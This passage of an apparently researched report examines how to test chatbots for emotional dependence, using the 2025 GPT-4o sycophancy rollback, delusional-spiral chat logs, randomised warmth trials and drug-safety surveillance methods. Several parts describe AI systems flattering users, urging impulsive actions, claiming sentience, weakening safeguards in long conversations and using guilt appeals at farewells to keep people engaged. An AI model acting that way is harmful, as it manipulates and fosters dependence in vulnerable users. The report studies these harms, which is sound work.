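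Mitchell and colleagues point out that users' goals shift over months, whereas tests are usually designed as if the user and their purpose stay the same. For example, someone who started using a chatbot for recipes may want company from it after a bereavement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went wrong partly because the company relied on short tests of whether users liked it. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

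Before the launch, the model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users trying to cause direct harm, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

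Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that a model update "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

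The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering people and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns.

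In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Kirk and colleagues later found that the appeal of warm models faded over a month, a change that an A/B test lasting a few days could not have detected.

OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update, which it withdrew after a few days, is only partly an example of slow-onset harm. Sycophancy often shows in a single reply, so a test designed to detect it could have caught the problem before launch, and OpenAI later said it was adding such tests. The problem also became obvious quickly because the change was large and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A slightly more flattering model that took three months to affect anyone could have passed the same checks and not drawn enough complaints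 in one weekend to be withdrawn. OpenAI did not say in its accounts of the update whether anyone became dependent on it in those few days.

### What chat logs of delusional spirals show

The harms that testers worry about can take far longer to develop than a test lasts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe more fully the 19 people whose logs Mehta and colleagues modelled. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and those with dates covered between 346 and 1,006 days.

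Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, which is well within the range of existing tests. The longest had 5,067, and even a test with 40 exchanges, or about 80 messages, would cover less than 2% of it.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, controlling for the message's position in the conversation. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within its next few messages.

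Summaries of individual logs show that the conversations can begin with ordinary requests. One person first asked for career advice, later talked mostly about spirituality and romance, and began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters after asking the chatbot to play the part. A tester who read only the opening requests would have no reason for concern.

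Of the 14 people who shared more than one conversation, 12 had their longest one in the first half of their history, so escalation did not simply mean longer and longer conversations. A company that watched only for steadily lengthening conversations could miss people like these.

The study can't show that romantic messages or claims of sentience prolonged the conversations, because people who were already deeply involved may have prompted those messages. The participants had come forward because of harm, many through a support group, and the study had no comparison group of users who had talked for as long without harm. An automated grader labelled the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters. Most of the messages whose model was known came from conversations with GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently. The logs are most useful for identifying behaviour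 to test for, and they can't show how common such spirals are.

### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

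OpenAI then built a test from difficult long conversations. In October it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn test of this kind. The August model gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October model was steadier. The test covered requests for instructions on suicide and self-harm. A model that keeps refusing those requests might still become more possessive towards a user over those 40 turns.

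An average over a whole conversation can also hide the timing of a safeguard. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often on ChatGPT's website. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on and the simulated user needed help more.

By May 2026 OpenAI was also addressing risks that become visible only across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI reported that safe replies in its multi-conversation tests of GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%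 or from 60% to 90%.

This work shows that a company can test for a pattern spread over several conversations. But the summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Dependence may develop without any single warning sign serious enough to record, so there would probably have been no summary of Daniel's evenings.

### What red-team tests do well

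Red-team tests are fast enough to run before every update, and testers can repeat them exactly. *EUDAIMONIA* reported results for 22 models in May 2026 and later used the same opening messages to test four models released in September.

Red-team tests can also cover situations too dangerous for a human trial. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment varying a chatbot's behaviour would give the best evidence on whether chatbots fuel delusions, but would be unethical. A tester can let a chatbot encourage a simulated user's delusion for a hundred turns without harming anyone.

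Red-team tests can catch behaviour that plausibly causes dependence, such as claiming to be sentient, declaring love or discouraging a user from seeing friends. However, SIM-VAIL warns that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce overtly harmful replies may increase emotional dependence. A red-team test could confirm that the harmful replies had stopped but miss any increase in dependence.

### Which improvements would help

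Longer simulations, memory that persists between test sessions, and human testers who return over several weeks would each remove part of the difficulty.

| Obstacle | Longer simulations | Persistent memory | Testers who return over weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is a change in the user | No help | No help | Help, if researchers measure the testers as well as the replies |
| The harm takes accumulated exposure | Help with drift in the chatbot's replies | Helps with effects carried between sessions | Help, up to the length of the test |
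| Only a vulnerable minority is at risk | Help with known vulnerabilities | No help | Help only with many testers, including vulnerable people |
| The product and its users change later | Can be repeated after an update | Covers only the memory features in the test | Little help |

Longer simulations can reveal replies that get worse late in a conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* includes 229 conversations from real use in which the first reply broke no rules but a later one did, so a test of the first reply alone would have passed them all. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances interviews two developers who propose testing chatbots in conversations of 20, 50 or 100 exchanges with simulated patients based on clinical cases. The developers have not yet validated the method with clinicians. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long simulations tend to drift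 into unrealistic situations and can't reveal risks that are missing from the simulator's training data. Morrin and colleagues suggest checking short tests against longer, clinically realistic conversations, which would show how much the short ones miss.

Testers could load a chatbot's persistent memory with six months of invented history before the first message, then see whether it uses what it has learned about someone to keep them talking. *Appendix A* (2026) proposes REACH-LC, a protocol for monitoring safety across several long sessions. Neither method would show how a person responds to a chatbot that remembers them.

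Of the three improvements, only using human testers who return for weeks can reveal a change in a person. The testers would need to report their sleep, their contact with friends and their urge to keep using the chatbot, and the test would have to last long enough for harm to appear. Even if 50 testers finished a 12-week test and none became dependent, the true rate could still be about 6%. Paid testers may also behave differently from people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely.

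These improvements don't solve the problem of change after release. A company can rerun a simulation when it updates a model, but it can't test a memory feature it hasn't built or recruit people who will start using the chatbot next year.

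## Randomised trials with human users

Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes its users by randomly assigning people to different versions. The groups then start with similar numbers of lonely people, heavy users and poor sleepers, so any later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. Since 2024 at least six research teams have assigned people to use a chatbot, or to give one up, for two to five weeks.

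### A trial that varied a chatbot's warmth

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to a drug study, because the researchers controlled the dose. In spring 2025, they enrolled 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned about 400 to each of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta. The versions differed in the strength of their relationship-seeking behaviour, with multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or debated British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

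About 90% of participants reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. If the warm versions had led unhappy people to quit, the results from those who stayed would have made warmth look safer than it was.

In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool used one of the versions for a single session and answered questions again a month later. An effect that appeared in the month-long trial but not in this study probably depends on repeated exposure.

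After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (those with positive multipliers) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any point.

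Participants' attachment to the chatbot grew over the month, although they felt less and less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average. Distress rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be a reaction to the ending.

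Warm versions also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 6 points. A single session with a warm version had no such effect a month later.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a multiplier of +0.5. With only five doses, the true peak could be some way above or below that value. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as a multiplier of +0.28, so making a typical chatbot a little warmer may increase attachment.

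The trial can't show that warmth alone made participants attached to the chatbot, because its tendency to agree with them may also have contributed. In laboratory tests across a slightly wider range of multipliers, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest.

### The goodbye test

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent of participants said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who finished at once.

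Some participants who said goodbye were probably being polite. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye to a chatbot they had used only once. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold versions, because goodbyes were also common with the coldest version. About 16% of people felt worse about that version after saying goodbye to it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. A goodbye is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it can express courtesy or curiosity as well as attachment.

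### No measurable benefit to health

Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Using a warm version of the AI for a month, rather than a cold one, had an effect of 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out an average benefit or harm much above a tenth of a standard deviation, but not serious harm to a few people.

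The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Compared with participants in the single-session study, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time that would have been better spent on other conversations. But people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the comparison between them is weaker evidence than the comparison within the trial.

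### Wanting more while liking less

The researchers also fitted a line through each participant's ratings to see whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They used separation distress as a proxy for wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.0% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency formation. However, liking fell in 41.1% of participants and wanting rose in 68.2%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.411 × 0.682) would show both. The size of the group is therefore no evidence that chatbots tend to make liking and wanting diverge. The classification also used only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their wanting rose from 10 to 12.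 It did not require participants to lose control of their use or be harmed by it.

A comparison between the randomised groups is more informative, and Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must use one product instead of another for one extra person to have the bad outcome. If p₁ is the share with the outcome in the exposed group and p₀ the share in the comparison group, then

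NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

The difference p₁ − p₀ has the same form as dependence liability, L, so a liability of 0.002 corresponds to a number needed to harm of 500.

Kirk and colleagues report a number needed to harm of 23 for warm versions against cold ones, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of an outcome are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. A rate of about 21% in the comparison group reproduces their figure:

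1. The comparison group's odds are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
2. The exposed group's odds are 1.28 × 0.266 = 0.340.
3. The exposed group's rate is 0.340 / 1.340 = 0.254.
4. The difference is 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

The number needed to harm depends heavily on the comparison group's rate. If only 2% of that group had shown the pattern, the same odds ratio would have given a number of about 183.

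The estimate is also imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 8.5 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or in the hundreds or more. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would have put the result at the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is stronger when people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version are compared with people who debated policy with a cold one. The odds ratio for that comparison was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11, which implies a rise from about 18% to 27%.

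The "harm" in both figures is a pattern in a month of ratings, and the comparison is with a colder chatbot. Neither figure means that one user in 23, or one in 11, becomes dependent.

### What a fixed timetable cannot show

Nearly all of these results are self-reported. The model dates from 2024 and is much smaller than the leading commercial models, so people might respond differently to a current chatbot.

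The fixed timetable is a more serious limit. Participants earned £12 an hour for conversations of a set length on set days. They could not increase their use of the trial's chatbot from ten minutes a night to three hours, or try to cut down and fail, so the trial could measure attachment but not impaired control. It also had no randomised group without a chatbot, though other researchers have since made that comparison.

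### Comparisons with word games, ordinary use and no AI

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults either to talk to the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the last day.

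Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 Replika users, 14 (22%) had continued for at least a few days and six were still using it. Of the 65 Wordle players, 40 (62%) had continued and 26 were still playing. Replika was clearly the weaker habit among people who had not chosen it. But continuing to play Wordle harms almost nobody, so continued use is weak evidence of impaired control. The trial was also too small to measure a low rate of dependence, since a chatbot that made 2% of its users dependent would have produced only about one case among 65 people.

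Chandra and colleagues compared 89 people who used an assigned chatbot for social and emotional purposes with 60 who kept using AI and the internet as usual. Over five weeks in 2024, attachment to the assigned chatbot rose by 33 percentage points, while scores on a scale of AI dependence did not rise significantly. Two features of the study probably inflated the rise in attachment. One of the five activities the researchers suggested was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some participants became attached because they were following instructions. The chatbot group also answered questions about one chatbot, while the other group answered about AI in general.

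In a larger trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no AI. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their contact with real people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with others, so there was no sign that the chatbot displaced human contact. Satisfaction might fall before contact does, but three weeks is too short to test this.

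Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing between conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the feeling of being understood declined. The two teams used different models, topics and questions, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots, and 55% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. A developer that chose between models on that test would pick the one that lowered satisfaction with human company.

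### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that give people a new chatbot can show how attachment begins, but researchers have to take a chatbot away to find out how it has already affected its users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

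Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also met more people in person, and some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so a chatbot may displace human contact even when people don't use it for company.

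The trial found no sign of withdrawal on average, as the longer, 14-day break had no significant effect on people's emotional state. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% kept to the break, which earned them an $80 bonus. But the researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone unwilling to stop for that amount, so the people most prone to withdrawal were the least likely to take part.

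The loneliness result has two other weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though an analysis that corrected for dropout gave similar results.

The follow-up also shows why usage logs are worth collecting. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not significant.

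### Hours of use are a choice

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, assigned each of their 981 participants to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). In the October 2025 revision of the paper, neither format nor conversation type had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 109 people in each combination, the trial could have missed small effects.

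People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these associations were small. The trial also did not randomise how long people talked. A participant who lost her job in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on her. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not account for this, because she lost her job later.

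Most of the trials contain both kinds of finding.

| Study | Effect of something chance decided | Association with something participants brought or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions raised separation distress | People with more distress wanted more AI companionship later |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice and topic had no significant effect | People who talked longer were lonelier and more dependent |
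| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika did not change loneliness compared with word games | People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness | People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping |

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up. This counts against the idea that every extra hour of use adds harm. To test this directly, researchers would have to randomise how many hours people spend with AI.

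### A chatbot version of the drug study

A company that plans to replace its chatbot with a warmer one could adapt the human abuse potential study. Each participant would have to use only one product, because attachment to the first chatbot could carry over to the second. Participants would each join one of five groups for 12 weeks.

| Group | What participants receive | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
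| New version | The whole app, as the company plans to release it | The product under test |
| Current version | The app it would replace | Shows what the update changes |
| Moderately warm model | A model steered to about the peak found by Kirk and colleagues | Positive control for attachment |
| Cold model | The same model, steered away from relationships | Low dose |
| Word games | A daily puzzle of similar length | Comparison without a chatbot |

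A chatbot's warmest setting may produce less attachment than a moderate one, whereas higher doses of a drug usually have stronger effects. A company that tested only its planned setting and an extreme one could therefore miss the setting that produces the most attachment. It should add groups that use slightly warmer and slightly cooler settings than the planned one. Researchers could also randomly assign some people a limit of 20 minutes of use a day and others no limit.

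A trial should test the new version with its real notifications, memory and farewell messages, because testing the model alone would leave out app features that keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps answered users' farewells with tactics such as guilt appeals, and these tactics increased engagement.

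Researchers should pay participants for answering surveys, not for using the chatbot. They could then ignore it, use it for five hours a night, or try to cut down, and the logs would record what they did.

To help blind participants, the trial would give all the chatbots the same name and appearance. Participants would notice whether theirs was warm, but they need not know which version was new or which result the researchers expected. At the end, they would guess their group. If harm appeared only among people who guessed correctly, expectation might explain it. Clinicians who interviewed participants would not know anyone's group. The comparison with people playing word games would be weaker, because they would know they had no chatbot.

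The moderately warm model serves as a positive control. It should raise separation distress above the cold model's level by more than a margin fixed in advance. This tests only whether the trial can detect attachment, because it would be wrong to give people a chatbot known to cause impairment. A finding of no extra impairment would therefore have to rely on the trial being large and long enough to detect it.

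After the measurements in week 12, researchers would ask a random half of each chatbot group to stop for two weeks and the other half to continue. This would replace the shorter pause in week 10, so that nobody faced two interruptions. Participants would earn no bonus for abstaining, and the app would keep a button that restored access at once. The logs would record who pressed it and how soon. The difference between the halves in mood and sleep would measure distress on separation. Two weeks may be too short to capture every effect, because in the trial by Zhao and colleagues the gap in time spent socialising was still widening when the break ended. Everyone would then have unrestricted access for a month, and researchers would record who came back unprompted.

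### Stopping rules and ethics

A trial of dependence needs rules for ending a participant's exposure and for ending the trial. A participant might leave the chatbot group if they talked of suicide, stopped going to work, or slept less than four hours on several nights because of the chatbot. Ending their access abruptly could make matters worse, so a clinician should be able to reduce it over several days.

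A committee independent of the company would compare serious events between the groups. If the groups are equal in size and the products do not differ, each event is equally likely to occur in either group. The chance that the first six would all occur in the new version's group is then 1 in 64, or 1.6%, so such a run would be a good reason to pause recruitment. But checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If the committee looked three times and applied a 5% threshold each time, it would have about an 11% chance of stopping a trial of two identical products. A threshold of about 2.2% at each look would bring the overall chance back to 5%.

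Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, ran weekly debriefs, and explained the study's purpose at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These results suggest that the study caused little sudden distress, but they are weaker evidence about dependence, because a person who is becoming dependent may enjoy every conversation and see nothing to report. Researchers should check on participants whose sleep, work or contact with friends is getting worse, even if they haven't complained.

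The positive control raises the hardest ethical question, because researchers would be giving people a product they expect to increase attachment. The argument for including it is that commercial chatbots are already nearly as warm, and people use them with no one monitoring their welfare. But a participant could grow attached to a model that the researchers then switch off. Limiting the positive control to four weeks, warning participants that it will end, and excluding people in acute crisis would reduce the risk.

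Excluding everyone who is lonely or has a history of mental illness would make the trial safer but much less useful, because the company would still release the chatbot to those people. Researchers could begin with people at low risk and admit more vulnerable participants once the committee had reviewed the first month. The problem is worse for teenagers. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano recruited only adults, so their results can't establish that a chatbot is safe for a 15-year-old.

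### How many people a trial needs

To compare two rates p₁ and p₀ with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial needs approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people in each group. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 25% and 21%, close to those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the expression in square brackets is 0.3534 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so n is about 1,700. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 on each side, which gave them roughly an even chance of detecting such a difference with a two-sided test.

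| Rates compared | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 25% and 21% | About 1,700 |
| 3.0% and 1.5% | About 1,500 |
| 0.30% and 0.15% | About 15,600 |

The last row shows how large a trial must be to detect a doubling in the share of weekly users who show heightened emotional attachment, which OpenAI estimates at 0.15%. Each group would need 15,600 people to finish the trial, so the company would have to recruit 19,500 per group if a fifth dropped out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Chandra and colleagues gave each active participant $115 for five weeks, and at that rate payments to two groups of 15,600 would total about $3.6 million. A large AI company would find it easier to pay this than to wait for the results.

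A trial can be smaller if it recruits people at higher risk. If both rates were ten times as high among very lonely people, the company would need only about 1,500 of them per group to detect a doubling. The result would apply to very lonely people, and the company would need a separate estimate of how many of its users are that lonely.

These figures are for detecting a difference. Under the FDA's approach to abuse potential, the company would instead have to show that any increase was smaller than a given margin. Suppose the true rate is 0.15% with both the old and new versions. To rule out an increase of 0.15 percentage points with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the company would need about 8,200 people per group for an 80% chance of success. To rule out an increase of 0.05 points, or one extra case per 2,000 users, it would need about 74,000 per group.

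### What a trial can settle before release

A company can use a four-week trial with a few thousand people to learn whether a new version increases attachment compared with the current one, whether its appeal fades, and whether it changes average loneliness or mood. A 12-week trial with unrestricted use could also detect whether the AI displaces human contact and whether it causes users to lose control of their use, if such losses are fairly common. Both effects would be easier to detect in a high-risk group. These results would justify delaying a version that increased attachment without making people better off.

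A trial of that length can't estimate harms that take a year to appear. Unless the trial is very large, it is also unlikely to detect an outcome that affects one or two users in a thousand. Results about a trait such as warmth may carry over to a new model better than results about a single version. The company could measure each new model's warmth and repeat the human trial when it falls well outside the tested range.

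A large company could study rarer outcomes by releasing the new version in stages. It would offer the new version to a random group of consenting adults, keep a similar group on the old one for 12 weeks, and ask both about sleep, work, friends and failed attempts to cut down their use. OpenAI's short trial of its April 2025 update compared ratings, preferences and usage instead. A product with hundreds of millions of users could easily supply two groups of 15,600, but getting enough people to answer would be harder. If one person in ten completed the monthly surveys, the company would have to enrol about 312,000 people. Those in most trouble might also be the first to stop replying.

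## Collecting and analysing reports of harm

A trial can count harm only among its participants, so once a medicine is on sale, drug regulators also take reports from anyone who suspects it has harmed someone. They call these spontaneous reports because people send them in outside any planned study. Each describes an adverse event, which the medicine may or may not have caused. Analysts search the reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new harm and need further study.

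### From one report to a signal

Suppose Helen, 52, has taken a new sleeping pill every night for four months. She runs out on holiday, and for five days she sweats, shakes and barely sleeps. When she gets more pills, the shaking stops within hours. She tells her pharmacist, who sends a report to MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. Helen, her doctor or a relative could also have sent the report, and the pill's manufacturer must pass on reports it receives to the FDA.

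By international convention, a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. The pharmacist could meet that standard in one sentence. This makes reporting easy, but an assessor can learn little from one sentence about what caused the event.

Next, a coder translates the pharmacist's words into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators share, so that a computer can count "the shakes" and "trembling hands" together. Choosing the terms takes judgement, and if the coder enters Helen's case as insomnia and tremor instead of drug withdrawal, a later search for dependence will probably miss it. *An independent assessment of MEDWatch reporting for abuse/dependence and withdrawal from Ultram* describes a check on this problem for the painkiller tramadol, sold as Ultram. Safety staff at a drug research institute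 classified the reports with World Health Organization terms, an independent committee classified them with psychiatric criteria, and researchers compared the resulting rates.

An assessor then judges how likely it is that the drug caused the event, based largely on whether the event began after the person took the drug, eased when they stopped (dechallenge) and returned when they restarted (rechallenge). The Naranjo scale, a ten-question checklist from 1981, gives two points if the event began after the drug was taken, one if it eased on dechallenge, two if it returned on rechallenge and two if there is no other plausible cause. The drug is rated a definite cause if the total is nine or more, a probable cause if it is five to eight, and a possible cause if it is one to four.

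Side effects usually begin after a person starts a drug and end after they stop, but withdrawal symptoms follow the reverse pattern. Helen's shaking began when she stopped the pills and ended when she restarted them, so an assessor who applied the checklist mechanically would count both facts against a link with the drug. Her sleepless nights are ambiguous because she originally took the pills for insomnia. The shaking is better evidence of withdrawal because she had never had it before.

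### Comparing one product with the rest

A single case like Helen's is rarely conclusive, so analysts check whether an event appears unusually often in a product's reports. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about product A and 2,000 about all other products.

| | Mention dependence | Do not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 (a) | 160 (b) | 200 |
| All other products | 100 (c) | 1,900 (d) | 2,000 |

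The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of A's reports that mention dependence by the same share for the other products:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 160) / (100 / 1,900) = 4.75

The PRR and ROR are similar when the event makes up a small share of the reports. One widely used rule flags a signal when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared, a measure of how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. Here chi-squared is about 69. The logarithm of the ROR has a standard error of √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or about 0.20, which gives a 95% interval for the ROR of 3.2 to 7.1.

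That interval allows only for chance. The larger problems with the ratio come from who reports and why.

### Why a ratio of reports is not a rate of harm

The database does not record how many people use each product. Suppose A has 10 million users and the other products have 20 million between them.

| | Product A | All other products |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of any kind per million users | 20 | 100 |
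| Dependence reports per million users | 4 | 5 |

A's users report dependence slightly less often than other people do. The PRR is 4 because they report everything else far less often.

Even the number of reports per million users does not measure the rate of harm, because most people who are harmed never report it. If one in 100 dependent users of Product A files a report, its 40 reports represent 4,000 dependent users, or 400 per million. If only one in 1,000 dependent users of the other products does, their 100 reports represent 100,000 dependent users, or 5,000 per million. Product A would then have the higher ratio even though its rate of harm was less than a tenth of that of the other products.

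Publicity or unrelated complaints can change the ratio even when the number of dependent people stays the same. If a newspaper story about dependence on A prompted 80 more users to report old cases, 120 of its 280 reports would mention dependence and the PRR would rise to 8.6. If a bad batch led to 200 complaints of stomach pain, the dependence share would fall to 40 in 400 and the PRR to 2. So while a high ratio is a reason to investigate a product, a low one is poor evidence that it is safe.

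### Benzodiazepines and the 2020 warning

Benzodiazepines, such as Valium and Xanax, calm anxiety and help people sleep. The FDA approved the first of them in 1960. In September 2020, it required every drug in the class to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about abuse, addiction, physical dependence and withdrawal. It had found that the existing prescribing information did not adequately warn of these risks (FDA, 2020).

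Doctors had long known that benzodiazepines can cause dependence, and the United States had treated them as controlled drugs since 1975. It was less clear how often dependence occurs in patients who take them as prescribed. Half of the patients who received benzodiazepine tablets in 2018 got them for two months or longer, and the FDA still described the exact risk of addiction as uncertain and data on dependence and withdrawal as scarce.

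As part of its review, the FDA examined 104 reports that patients and health professionals had sent it between 1968 and mid-2019. It chose them from a much larger set because they were detailed, so the count can't be used to estimate how common the problem was. About 80% described withdrawal. Most of the patients said they had become dependent on a drug prescribed for treatment, some within days or weeks, and some had symptoms for years after stopping.

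The reports also help explain why dependence can go unnoticed. The FDA found withdrawal hard to tell apart from a return of the original illness. A patient who assumes the illness has returned goes back to the drug and has no reason to report withdrawal. Similarly, someone who feels desperately lonely after giving up a chatbot may conclude they needed it all along. The FDA also noted that people who abuse the drugs are unlikely to report the abuse directly.

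### Tramadol and active surveillance

Tramadol, a weak opioid painkiller, was expected to cause little abuse when it went on sale in the United States in March 1995. CancerNetwork, a medical news site, reported in 1996 that experience in Europe suggested 1.5 cases of abuse per 100,000 patients. An FDA advisory committee recommended leaving the drug uncontrolled, partly because doctors often undertreat pain and hesitate to prescribe controlled drugs. In return, the manufacturer had to fund a programme, run by an independent committee, to detect unexpectedly high levels of abuse.

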